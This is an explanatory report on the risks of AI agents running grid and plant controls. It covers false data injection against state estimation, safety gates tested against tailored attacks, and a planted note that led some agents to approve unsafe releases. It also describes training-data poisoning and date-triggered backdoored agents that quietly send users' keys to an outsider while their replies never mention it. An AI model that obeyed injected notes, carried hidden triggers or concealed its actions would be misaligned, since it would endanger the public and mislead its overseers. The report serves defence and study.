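The staff had known since October that the readings were low and had lowered the stopping level by 2 feet. That put it 3 feet below the lowest part of the wall, which was not enough to allow for a 4-foot error. A gauge in the power station had shown the full error a day earlier, but the plant didn't use that gauge to control the pumps.

The reservoir also had two backup probes that didn't depend on the false level readings and would stop the pumps if water touched both for a minute. But the higher probe was at 1,597.7 feet, so water could pour over the low part of the wall without reaching it. Police investigators found that employees had raised the probes to fill the reservoir higher and generate more electricity, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). Hendron and colleagues left open when and why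 the probes had been moved.

### How a grid's state is estimated

An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately, which is called false data injection. On a power grid, the attacker also has to get the false readings past a check.

Control centres can't measure every point on a grid, and every meter is slightly wrong. Their software therefore looks for the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the readings together, a calculation called state estimation. In its simplest form, the readings follow

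z = H·x + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state of the grid and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers, worked out from the wiring and the properties of the lines, that gives the reading each meter should show for any given state. The best estimate of x is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped.

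The software then checks how well the estimate fits the readings. If the estimate were exactly right and the meters perfect, the readings would be H·x̂. The residual, z − H·x̂, is the difference between the actual readings and these values. If its overall size exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary meter errors rarely push the residual above it.

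Suppose 5 megawatts flow into a junction and leave along two wires, 3 on one and 2 on the other, with a meter on each of the three wires. If the meter on the 2-megawatt wire breaks and reads 1, the meters show 5 megawatts going in and only 4 coming out. No possible state of the grid fits all three readings, so there is a residual. If an attacker instead changes that reading to 1 and the incoming reading to 4, the readings add up and there is no residual, even though two of the three are false.

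Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a grid of any size. Let c be the error that the attacker wants to introduce into the estimate. If the attacker adds a = H·c to the readings, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − H·x̂) + (a − H·c) = z − H·x̂

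The residual is the same as before the attack, so readings that passed the check then will still pass. At the junction, c lowers the last flow by 1, and H·c lowers the first and last readings by 1 each.

Engineers' existing methods for catching groups of related bad readings all relied on the residual, so they could not be counted on to catch an attacker. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to falsify only 10 meters to insert a chosen error into one part of the estimate.

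The attack is harder in practice than in theory. In a longer paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker has to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service. The attacker also has to control meters that are often inside protected substations. The proof applies to a simplified, linear model of the grid, which is less accurate for large systems. An experienced operator might also notice that something looks wrong.

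AI could weaken some of these obstacles. If an agent acts on the estimate by itself, an experienced operator may never look at it. An AI project may also make the attacker's research easier. CISA warns that gathering a plant's operational data in one place gives attackers material for a more targeted attack. On a line with many solar plants, not all the meters are behind a fence. Xia cites Forescout research that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

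### TwinGridShield

Most recent proposals for AI agents on the grid test each action on a computer model of the grid, often called a digital twin, before allowing it. *ADMITBench* (2026), which proposes a common format for judging AI-generated industrial advice, describes several similar designs for process plants, including agents that simulate their response to a fault before carrying it out.

In TwinGridShield, a small example that Rafy published in August 2026, the agent has no login for the equipment and can propose only four things: changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line, cutting part of the supply at one location, or doing nothing. The gate calculates the power flows that would follow and checks that the grid stays connected, that no line or generator exceeds its rating, and that the supply cuts stay within a set limit. If a check fails, the gate blocks the action and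 sends it to a human operator with a list of the limits it would break. The gate never reads the text that led to the proposal, so clever wording can't get an action past it.

Rafy tested the gate on a simulated grid with 14 nodes. A random generator stood in for a misled AI model and was set to propose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, so the test doesn't measure how easily a real model can be misled. In 500 attacked trials, the generator made 421 unsafe proposals. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 of them through, while TwinGridShield let none through. TwinGridShield also blocked no safe actions and usually took less than half a millisecond.

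The paper explains that the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gate judged each action with the same grid model that defined which actions were unsafe. The gate's judgments could hardly differ from that definition. A second test is more informative because it gave the gate wrong information.

| What was wrong | Size of the error | Unsafe actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
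| Measured demand, too high or too low | up to 5% | 1.9% |
| | up to 20% | 5.6% |
| Line ratings, all too optimistic | 5% | 10.2% |
| | 20% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less harm than errors in equipment ratings. Some demand figures were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out, but the false ratings all overstated how much the equipment could safely carry. An attacker would choose errors of that kind, and an owner might introduce them by being slow to record that old equipment can no longer carry its original load.

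TwinGridShield's calculation leaves out voltage, so it couldn't be used for the decision on the solar line. A gate there needs a fuller model that includes voltage, with the voltage before the action as an input.

### The solar line with a false estimate

Suppose the voltage limit on the solar line is 1.05 and the true voltage at the line's highest point is 1.042. An attacker has falsified reports from several plants, so the operator's software estimates this voltage as 1.034. The plants ask to export more power, which would raise it by 0.012. Based on the false estimate, the voltage would rise to 1.046, which is within the limit, but the true voltage would reach 1.054.

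| Source of the starting voltage | Before | Predicted rise | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified estimate | 1.034 | 0.012 | 1.046 | Approve |
| Independent meter | 1.042 | 0.012 | 1.054 | Refuse |

The gate approves the request because it uses the falsified estimate, even though its arithmetic is correct and its model of the line may be perfect. The true voltage rises to 1.054. On a 120-volt household supply, that is about half a volt over the ceiling.

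If the AI agent used the same estimate, it would have recommended the release for the same reason that the gate approved it. An operator who saw both results might feel more confident, although the second result added no information. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. Safety engineers call the wider problem common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness.

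A household smart meter near the point of highest voltage would give the gate an accurate reading, because its data reaches the operator by a route the attacker doesn't control. The gate would add the predicted rise to the meter's reading of 1.042, get 1.054 and refuse.

Real meters aren't exact, though. If this one read 0.005 too low, the gate would calculate 1.049 and approve the unsafe release. If it read slightly too high, the gate could block a release that would have ended safely at 1.049. Using several meters makes the gate less likely to miss a violation, but each added meter is another chance for an error to block a safe request.

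### What independent evidence is worth

Xia's November 2026 preprint tests this idea on 1,654 simulated requests, all designed to end close to the limit. A separate program holds the true state of the line and scores the decisions. The attacker controls everything the solar plants report and knows the operator's model, but can't alter the substation's sensors or the smart meters.

Such an attack is hard to detect on a local line. The residual check depends on meters whose readings overlap, as they did at the junction, and a local line has few of them. When almost nothing else measures a quantity, the estimate follows the single reported value and leaves almost no residual. The attack typically raised the alarm statistic by 0.9, while setting off the alarm required a rise of about 30.

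The ordinary gate, which included the residual check, approved 95 percent of the 147 unsafe requests in the attacked set. Without the attack, it would have refused 99 percent of them. A gate with independent evidence approved 3.1 percent.

The independent gate starts with the same checks as the ordinary one. It then reads up to four smart meters at the points where the release should raise the voltage most and adds the predicted rise to each reading. If any total is above 1.05, it refuses the request. If the request passes, the gate carries out a quarter or half of the release as a trial and compares the measured change with the prediction. Refused requests go to a human operator.

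| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Safe requests refused, no attack | Unsafe requests approved, one plant recorded on the wrong phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% | 42% |
| With a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% | 13% |
| With a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% | 0% |
| Asking the solar plants again | 94% | 3% | 41% |
| Independent meters | 3% | 21% | 28% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3% | 22% | 12% |

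A safety margin is easy to add but worked poorly here. The attacker knew its size and pushed the estimate a little further to get past it, and the margin also caused safe requests close to the limit to fail. Asking the solar plants again didn't help because the attacker repeated the false values.

The gate's effectiveness also depends on how it uses the independent readings. Xia tried feeding the same four readings into the state estimator instead of checking requests against them directly. When both methods were tuned to reject the same share of safe requests, the estimator approach approved 32 percent of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8 percent. The estimator blended a few true readings with many false ones, so its estimate typically moved only about a sixth of the way back to the true value. Giving all the solar plants' reports very little weight closed most of the gap between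 the two methods, but an owner would have to know beforehand which reports to distrust.

The independent gate refused 22 percent of safe requests, which would be a serious problem if it happened every day. The everyday rate would probably be lower, because the test used only requests that would have ended near the limit, and most refusals were among the closest of those. The meter check refused 56 percent of safe requests that would have ended less than 0.25 percent below the limit, but only 1 percent of those that would have ended at least 0.75 percent below it. Reading sixteen meters instead of four cut unsafe approvals to 0.2 percent but raised refusals of safe requests to 37 percent.

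#### Attacks aimed at the new gate

The attacker in those tests had designed the false data to beat the ordinary gate. When Xia let the attacker target the independent gate, that gate approved 87 percent of unsafe requests.

The smart meters still gave the right starting voltage, but the operator's model calculated the predicted rise partly from the output the solar plants reported. The attacker could make a large release look small by falsifying that output. In the earlier example, if the predicted rise shrinks from 0.012 to 0.007, a true reading of 1.042 gives a predicted voltage of 1.049, and the release is approved. The trial step didn't catch the attack because the change measured during the trial still matched the false prediction.

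Xia closed this gap by calculating the rise from the export caps, which the operator sets and the attacker can't falsify. Tailored attacks then got 20 percent of unsafe requests through this independent gate, compared with 78 percent through the gate that fed the readings into the estimator. Nearly all the unsafe requests that the independent gate approved would have exceeded the limit slightly. It approved only 1.7 percent of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 percent.

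For an owner who expects a determined attacker, 20 percent is a better guide than 3.1 percent. It could still be too low, because the attacker chose from only 18 candidate attacks for each request. But few real attackers will know the operator's model and the gate's exact settings, as this one did, so it could also be too high. The 87 percent result may be more useful than either figure, because it came from a gate whose designer had looked for shared evidence and still missed some.

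#### Wrong records

The gate's information can be wrong even without an attack. A local power line usually has three live wires, called phases, and utilities' records often list a customer on the wrong one. If that customer is a solar plant, the gate's model adds the plant's power to the wrong wire and predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place.

With one such error in the records, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests. Independent meters helped much less than they had against false data, because the operator uses the same faulty records to look up which phase each meter is on. The trial step helped because it measures how the line actually behaves, regardless of what is in the records. Using the meters and the trial step together reduced approvals to 12 percent of unsafe requests.

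Other errors followed a similar pattern. When the resistance of one branch was 60 percent higher than recorded, the ordinary gate approved 24 percent of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 10 percent. The residual check caught the largest errors, such as a switch whose position was recorded incorrectly. But the ordinary gate then refused every safe request too, and would have continued to until someone corrected the record.

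A wrong record affects the safety gate in the same way whether a clerk entered it by mistake or an intruder entered it deliberately. An owner can reduce both risks by comparing records with meter data, which is tedious but doesn't require AI or a new gate.

### AI agents that checked for themselves

These results would be the same if a person or a simple script had made the requests. Xia also put AI agents in the role of the operator. The agents without a gate did much better than the ordinary gate, although Xia had expected them to fail in the same way because they had the same false estimate.

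The agents were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a release, read up to twelve smart meters and carry out one trial step. They were not required to read the meters, but did so in 89 to 100 percent of cases. When the meters near the solar plants showed a higher voltage than the estimate, the agents approved only part of the request, refused it or passed it to a person. When false data was the only attack, none of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests pushed the line over its limit. A script that relied on the estimate approved all of those requests.

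The 174 decisions are weaker evidence than 174 independent ones would be, because they came from only 29 situations, each given to three models under two kinds of attack. The agents also had good tools, since every result was labeled with the source of its data and they could read the smart meters. An agent without such a second source couldn't have made the check, however careful it was.

A second script, which checked the meters by a fixed rule, also prevented every violation under false data. It carried out 87 percent of the safe release requested, compared with 68 to 76 percent for the agents. Much of the agents' success therefore seems to come from having independent meters, which conventional software can also use. The agents may have had an advantage when the records were wrong. In 23 unsafe requests with a phase error, the script allowed 6 violations, Haiku 4, Sonnet 1 and Opus none,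 but these numbers are too small to confirm an advantage.

The agents were less reliable once Xia added a note, supposedly from the company managing the solar plants, saying that no verification was needed. Language models don't reliably separate information from instructions, and two of the three agents approved unsafe requests. Haiku approved 2 of 29 in full without reading a meter, and Opus approved none. Sonnet approved 1 after reading twelve meters, all at the plants making the request rather than at the points where the voltage would rise most.

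The independent gate would have blocked all three approvals. Across the experiment, adding it to the agents' decisions removed seven violations and caused none. Putting the checking procedure in the agents' prompts was a poor replacement for the gate. With those instructions, the agents approved no unsafe request in full under false data, even with the note. But when the records contained a phase error, Sonnet's violations rose from 1 to 4 and Opus's from 0 to 2, while Haiku's fell from 4 to 1. These three changes could all be due to chance.

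In a further experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could choose whether to use the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in all of them, even when the misleading note was present. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly passed. Leaving the check optional would still be risky, because the attackers in these experiments didn't adapt to the agents' habits. It would also bring little benefit, since compulsory use lowered safe release by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

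The study covers only one simulated line and one developer's models, but it complicates the usual comparison between AI and fixed control software. A PLC that receives a false voltage checks it against another reading only if a programmer has set it up to do so. An AI agent may check without being told to, but a sentence in a file may also lead it to stop checking.

### Limits that don't depend on the AI model

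A safety system acts when its own instruments show that a limit has been crossed, whereas a gate acts on a prediction before the action happens. On the solar line, a relay with its own voltage sensor could disconnect a plant whenever the voltage stayed too high. It would end the 1.054 overvoltage whether the cause was a planted note, a false estimate or a wrong record. However, the plant would lose all of its output when a small reduction would have been enough.

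Such limits work well for quantities that one instrument can measure and that are dangerous above a known value, such as the pressure in a tank or the voltage on a wire. The owner can set the limit without knowing how the AI model makes decisions or how someone might mislead it.

But the safety system has to be separate from the AI controller. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems to get around safety measures, so the controller shouldn't be able to change the safety limits or switch off the protection. The two also shouldn't share sensors. Even a safety system with its own sensors can fail if an intruder reaches it, as the Triton attackers did, or if somebody sets the limit in the wrong place, as happened with the probes at Taum Sauk.

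A voltage relay can't detect harm that keeps the voltage within its limits. Suppose an attacker uses a false story about repairs to persuade the agent to hold the solar plants at half their output on sunny days. If the plants total about 8 megawatts, that wastes around 24 megawatt-hours over six hours of strong sun. The reduced output lowers the voltage, so every safety check passes. In a factory, a temperature that is slightly wrong for weeks could spoil a product without coming near a dangerous value.

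Limits on how an agent changes settings can contain part of this problem. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an LLM agent at a working plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Fixed code checks each change the agent proposes. It checks whether the setting is on an approved list, whether the new value is within a permitted range, and whether a person has changed anything recently. Further rules limit the size of each step, the total change per hour and the cumulative change, and require a wait between changes. The code then writes the new value, reads it back and records the command.

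The cumulative limit matters most for preventing slow harm. An agent allowed to change a temperature by half a degree every hour could move it by 12 degrees in a day without breaking the rule on step size. A cumulative limit of 2 degrees would stop the agent after four steps.

But 2 degrees may be enough to ruin a sensitive product, and a much tighter limit would leave the agent little useful work. To catch harm within the limits, someone has to compare the results with evidence from outside the control system, such as laboratory tests of the product or the solar plants' output on days with similar sunshine. That can take days or weeks, while the process keeps running.

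## Tampering with the model, its training data or its supply

An attacker who alters the AI model itself may need to succeed only once, whereas one who relies on planted tickets or false readings has to get one to the plant for each attack. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. On the solar line, a backdoored agent might handle every request correctly for months, then start approving releases it should refuse after a certain date or when it reads a certain phrase.

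Attackers have done much the same to fixed control software. Stuxnet inserted its own code into the PLCs at Natanz and waited for the right conditions before changing the motor speeds.

### From training data to the control room

Like PLC code, the solar line's agent would have a supply chain, probably made up of several companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model on public text, a supplier tunes it on grid records, an integrator connects it to the voltage estimates and the export caps, and a cloud company runs it.

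| Stage | Who could alter the AI model or its surroundings | Nearest equivalent for a PLC |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages or documents the developer collects | Manuals and specifications that the programmer works from |
| Weights | The developer's staff, an intruder, or whoever publishes a modified copy | The maker's firmware and ready-made code libraries |
| Site-specific tuning | The supplier, or anyone who can edit the plant's records | The control program and its settings |
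| Connected tools | The tools' makers, or whoever maintains the connections | Communication modules and their drivers |
| Hosting | The cloud company's staff, or an intruder there | The PLC itself, in a cabinet on the owner's site |
| Updates | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | Firmware updates, and program changes from an engineer's computer |

Of these targets, training data has the weakest equivalent in fixed control software. A false manual could mislead a PLC programmer, but the mistake would end up in the code as a rule that a colleague could read. A false training document slightly changes some of the model's weights and leaves no such rule to read.

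Fewer people can tamper with site-specific tuning, but those who can are closer to the plant. If the supplier trains the agent on five years of dispatchers' decisions, someone who can edit those records could make one company's requests look as if they had always been safe. An attacker could tamper with a narrow controller's training data or simulator in the same way.

An attacker can change the weights without breaking into a developer's systems, because anyone can modify an open-weight model and upload the result to a public repository. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. Researchers have studied connected tools less. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, finds that most work still deals with the language model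 and that few studies look at the whole agent.

### What a matching checksum shows

A delivered model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with each as a separate problem. Hostile code hidden in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads the file, but this is ordinary malware, which standard scanners look for. Poisoned weights contain only numbers, so malware scanners can't detect them.

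Owners can check either kind of file for unauthorised changes with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents:

c = H(file)

The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, and the owner calculates it again after delivery. The hash function is designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. This check works as well for a huge weights file as for a small PLC program. But a match shows only that the owner has the file the developer published, so the check can't detect a backdoor that was already there when the developer calculated the hash.

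An engineer can read the rules in a PLC program. If an attacker added a rule that raised the export cap on a certain date, it would appear as a line in the program, and a proof tool like the one Dantas and colleagues describe could catch it. With a weights file, the owner can only run the model and watch what it does, or search for statistical traces of tampering.

### Firmware is seldom inspected either

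Hardly anyone fully inspects conventional industrial software either, so this weakness is not unique to AI models. A PLC program runs on firmware that the maker delivers in compiled form. Few plant owners have the staff to reverse-engineer it, so in practice they trust the maker's digital signature.

SolarWinds, which sells the network-monitoring program Orion, is the standard example of a compromised software supply. In 2020 attackers who had broken into the system that builds Orion inserted hostile code into its updates. SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates as usual, so their signatures were valid. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

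Reading a controller's fixed program can also fail to reveal tampering. Symantec's analysts found that Stuxnet hid its inserted code from anyone who viewed the PLC's program through an infected computer, so the engineers at Natanz could have read every line on the screen and found nothing wrong.

In everyday use, a signed model differs little from a signed firmware update, but the difference becomes large once somebody suspects tampering. After the SolarWinds attack, analysts took the update apart, found the hostile code, worked out what it did and told other companies how to search for it. Nobody can yet do that reliably with a suspect set of weights. The PLCs that an AI agent controls also still run on firmware that the owner has to trust.

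### The 250 documents

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, repeating each set-up three times to allow for chance.

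They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled about 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

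This training result is striking, but it falls far short of demonstrating an attack on infrastructure. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which would be of little use to an attacker targeting a control agent. The software receiving the agent's commands would reject them, so the agent would be broken but not dangerous. The models in the experiment had no tools and controlled nothing. They were also small by 2026 standards, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

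The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and later expose the plant's agent to the trigger. Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The argument is sound, even though Anthropic sells models and has a reason to be reassuring.

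For a plant, the study's smaller experiments on fine-tuning may matter more. A supplier would adapt a model to a site by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a limited set of examples. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, so a supplier can't rely on good records to offset a few hundred bad ones. Souly and colleagues add that researchers know less about how easily an attacker could gain access to fine-tuning data, some of which comes from outside contractors.

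### An agent that does something extra

Backdoors triggered by a cue became widely known through *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on cues such as the stated year. The backdoors survived the safety training that developers normally use, which shows that such training doesn't reliably remove them. The researchers had full control over how the models were trained, so the paper doesn't show that an outsider could plant such backdoors through web pages.

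Those models produced harmful text. In September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues came closer to the solar line with small agents that use tools. The agents carried out software tasks correctly until the date in their input reached a chosen year. From then on, they also copied the user's passwords or keys to an outsider without being asked. This extra action ran in at least 99.6 percent of triggered requests, and in the main test no reply mentioned it. An unmodified model that had the same action in its record mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time. Scores on 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

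Checking the actions themselves worked much better. A monitor that examined each action before it ran caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones, or about 17 false alarms a day at 1,000 actions a day. But all the malicious actions were identical, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would handle varied ones. The check also added about half a second per action, which is too long for a PLC but tolerable for the solar line's agent.

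A plant's owner therefore needs a log from the equipment that receives the commands, because an agent's summary of its work is not evidence of what it did. A gate also has to check every command before it reaches the equipment, including commands the agent never mentions. On the solar line, the gate would then run the same voltage calculation on a hidden command to raise an export cap as on an open one, but it would still pass commands from a backdoor that held the caps slightly too low.

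### Searching for a backdoor

Several groups tried in 2026 to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's scanner exploits three tendencies of poisoned models. They tend to focus on the trigger and ignore the rest of the prompt. They often memorise the examples used to poison them and can be prompted to repeat fragments. Incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger also tend to activate the backdoor, which makes the trigger easier to find.

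*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If one in 100 models on a repository had this kind of backdoor, a clean scan would lower the chance that a particular model had one to about one in 800, taking the results at face value. That reduction is useful, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20 percent.

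The scanner needs the model's files, so an owner can't use it on a model available only through a supplier's service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but a control agent's hidden behaviour could vary with the situation, like the insecure program code that Microsoft found harder to detect. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the defender has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model to compare it with. A utility that has downloaded a model is in roughly this position.

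The simplest search method worked best. It tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 set-ups and among the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list. The list covers triggers made of a single entry, but testing combinations would mean trying 576 million ordered pairs or nearly 14 trillion triples. More sophisticated methods never found the trigger and mostly turned up other phrases that also made the model misbehave.

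One of the backdoors in ToxScreen responded to the subject under discussion rather than to a trigger phrase. For a control agent, the trigger might be a combination of ordinary circumstances, such as a hot Sunday with one line out for repair. Hughes and colleagues consider triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation the most dangerous kind, but they didn't test them.

A search for a backdoor's trigger may still give a useful hint even if it doesn't find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases close to the real trigger highest, though none of them activated the backdoor. An investigator would at least know which subject to look into.

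Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. In controlled experiments cited by *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple detectors trained on a model's internal signals almost always detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, sometimes without any information about the trigger. The paper also cites a specialised form of training that helped to remove backdoors. Both methods are promising, but they need access to the model's internals, and nobody appears to have tried them on a model that controls equipment.

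#### A limit in theory

An early proof showed how to plant a backdoor in a neural network that no efficient program could detect, even with access to all the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof covers only networks with a single layer and randomly drawn weights, and the weights of a trained language model don't fit that description. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a stronger result for networks with many layers, where no method could detect the backdoor, however much computing power it had.

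The backdoors in that research let their maker fool the network with specially altered inputs, so they differ from an agent that waits for a date and then issues commands. The results are a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of safety, but they don't show that real attackers can build undetectable control agents. An owner who needs certainty about one requirement can enforce it with a fixed gate.

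### Operating data as a target

Tuning a model to a site requires collecting the site's data, which an attacker can want more than the model. CISA distinguishes two kinds of data. Network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams stay valuable for years because plants change slowly. Readings such as voltages and flow rates normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer.

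Training data can contain the plant-specific knowledge an attacker needs to cause hidden damage. For the solar line, it might include several years of voltages, the wiring records and every past decision on a release. An outsider with all of this would know which plants raise the voltage most and how close to the limit the operator usually lets it go. In a weapons factory, similar data could reveal designs.

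Much of this data exists without AI. Plants keep years of readings for maintenance, and engineering contractors hold copies of the drawings. An AI project usually adds another, organised copy, often held by an outside company. CISA advises owners to find out where a supplier stores their data and who can access it from abroad, and to forbid training on it if they wish. An owner who has already handed over the data can change the contract but can't easily remove the data from a model already trained on it.

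### A model that somebody else can change or switch off

A PLC keeps running its program even if its manufacturer goes bankrupt, but a hosted model depends on the company whose computers it runs on. Even without an attack, that company can change the model, retire it or refuse to supply it.

OpenAI has both changed a model in ways that affected its behavior and withdrawn a model at short notice. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it began withdrawing the update within days. For a chatbot this was mostly an embarrassment, but a control-room agent that became equally eager to please might approve more requests, even with the same instructions and tools. In March 2023 OpenAI gave developers only a few days' notice that it would shut down public access to Codex, its model for writing programs. A software company can usually switch to another model,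 but a utility that had spent months testing one would have to start again.

Governments can also interrupt supply. CISA reminds owners that foreign companies must obey their own governments, whose orders may conflict with a customer's interests. An attacker may also be able to cut off a hosted model by breaking the plant's internet connection, which requires much less skill than planting a backdoor.

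How much an interruption matters depends on what the model does. If the solar line's agent becomes unavailable, the local rule keeps limiting the voltage and a dispatcher goes back to judging requests by hand, though some solar power is wasted in the meantime. The consequences would be worse at a plant that had let its older automation lapse. Fixed control software also depends on suppliers, since solar plants already report through their vendors' cloud services and PLC owners rely on manufacturers for spare parts. But those PLCs can make each decision without connecting to a supplier.

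### What owners can demand and do

CISA advises owners to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, and for an explanation of where any AI model in it comes from and where it runs. It also says suppliers should warn customers if they find signs that the model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A bill of materials would help an owner quickly check whether the plant uses a model newly found to be bad. It would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among the billions of words in a model's training data, and the developer may not know about them either.

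If the owner runs the model on its own premises, the data stays on site, no outside company can withdraw the model, and the owner can scan the model's files and monitor its internal signals. But the owner must then secure and maintain the model, and has fewer models to choose from. The four models that best resisted planted instructions in Anthropic's July 2026 comparison, all made by Anthropic, are available only as hosted services. An owner who moves to a local model to avoid supplier problems may therefore get one that is more vulnerable to planted instructions.

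An owner can also pin the version, which means keeping the same model until a new one passes the owner's tests. This is easy with a local copy, but a hosted model can stay pinned only while the supplier keeps the old version running, so the contract should state how long that will be. Pinning also preserves any flaw in the model, including a backdoor, and CISA recommends regular updates for AI models. An owner can both pin and update by treating each update like a change to a PLC program and installing it only after testing.

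Such a test has to be fairly large. If a model handles n independent test cases without an unsafe decision, the owner can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate on cases like those is below about

3 / n

To support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, the agent would have to handle some 300 requests without a mistake, and the owner would have to repeat the test for each new version. This takes little effort on a simulated line. CISA suggests starting on test equipment, moving to a realistic copy of the plant that may include real controllers, and only then connecting the model to production. These stages are unlikely to expose a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger, because the trigger will probably not occur in the tests. Testing does catch updates that have made the model worse, which are much more common than backdoors.

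One-way data flow, in which readings leave the plant and no commands come back, limits what a compromised model can reach. This works for a model that only gives advice, but the solar line's agent changes export caps, so it needs a return path. The owner could make that path as narrow as possible by using fixed code to reject everything except a plant's identity and a number between zero and that plant's capacity. A backdoored agent could still send a bad number, but it couldn't use the connection to reprogram a controller or explore the network.

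## How AI-controlled plants fail, and how the fault is found and repaired

An AI agent can send a solar plant the same wrong value whether it has a backdoor or has made an ordinary mistake. The owner has to notice the problem, keep the plant running, and find the cause before fixing it. Fixed control software has a long record of such failures, but general-purpose AI models have almost none at working plants because so few of them control anything there yet. Most claims about how they would fail therefore rest on official guidance, simulations and reasoning from how the models work.

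### The alarm failure of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without warning. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that their grid was in order. About two hours later, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that 50 million people lost power.

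*August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the failure almost minute by minute. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then got stuck on one event, and new data piled up until it overflowed the program's buffers. The main server failed at 14:41, and the system switched to a backup, as designed. But the switch carried over the stuck program unchanged, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

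Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The start-up checks showed every process running, so the staff believed they had solved the problem and didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. The alarms were still frozen, and the first of three high-voltage lines had already sagged into a tree and disconnected. A dispatcher didn't realise until 15:42 that the alarm system had failed.

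Most of the control-room software still worked. It kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. One of these companies phoned at 14:32 to report that a line had briefly tripped, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call. Several control-room charts drew flat lines while the servers were down, because the pens stayed at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

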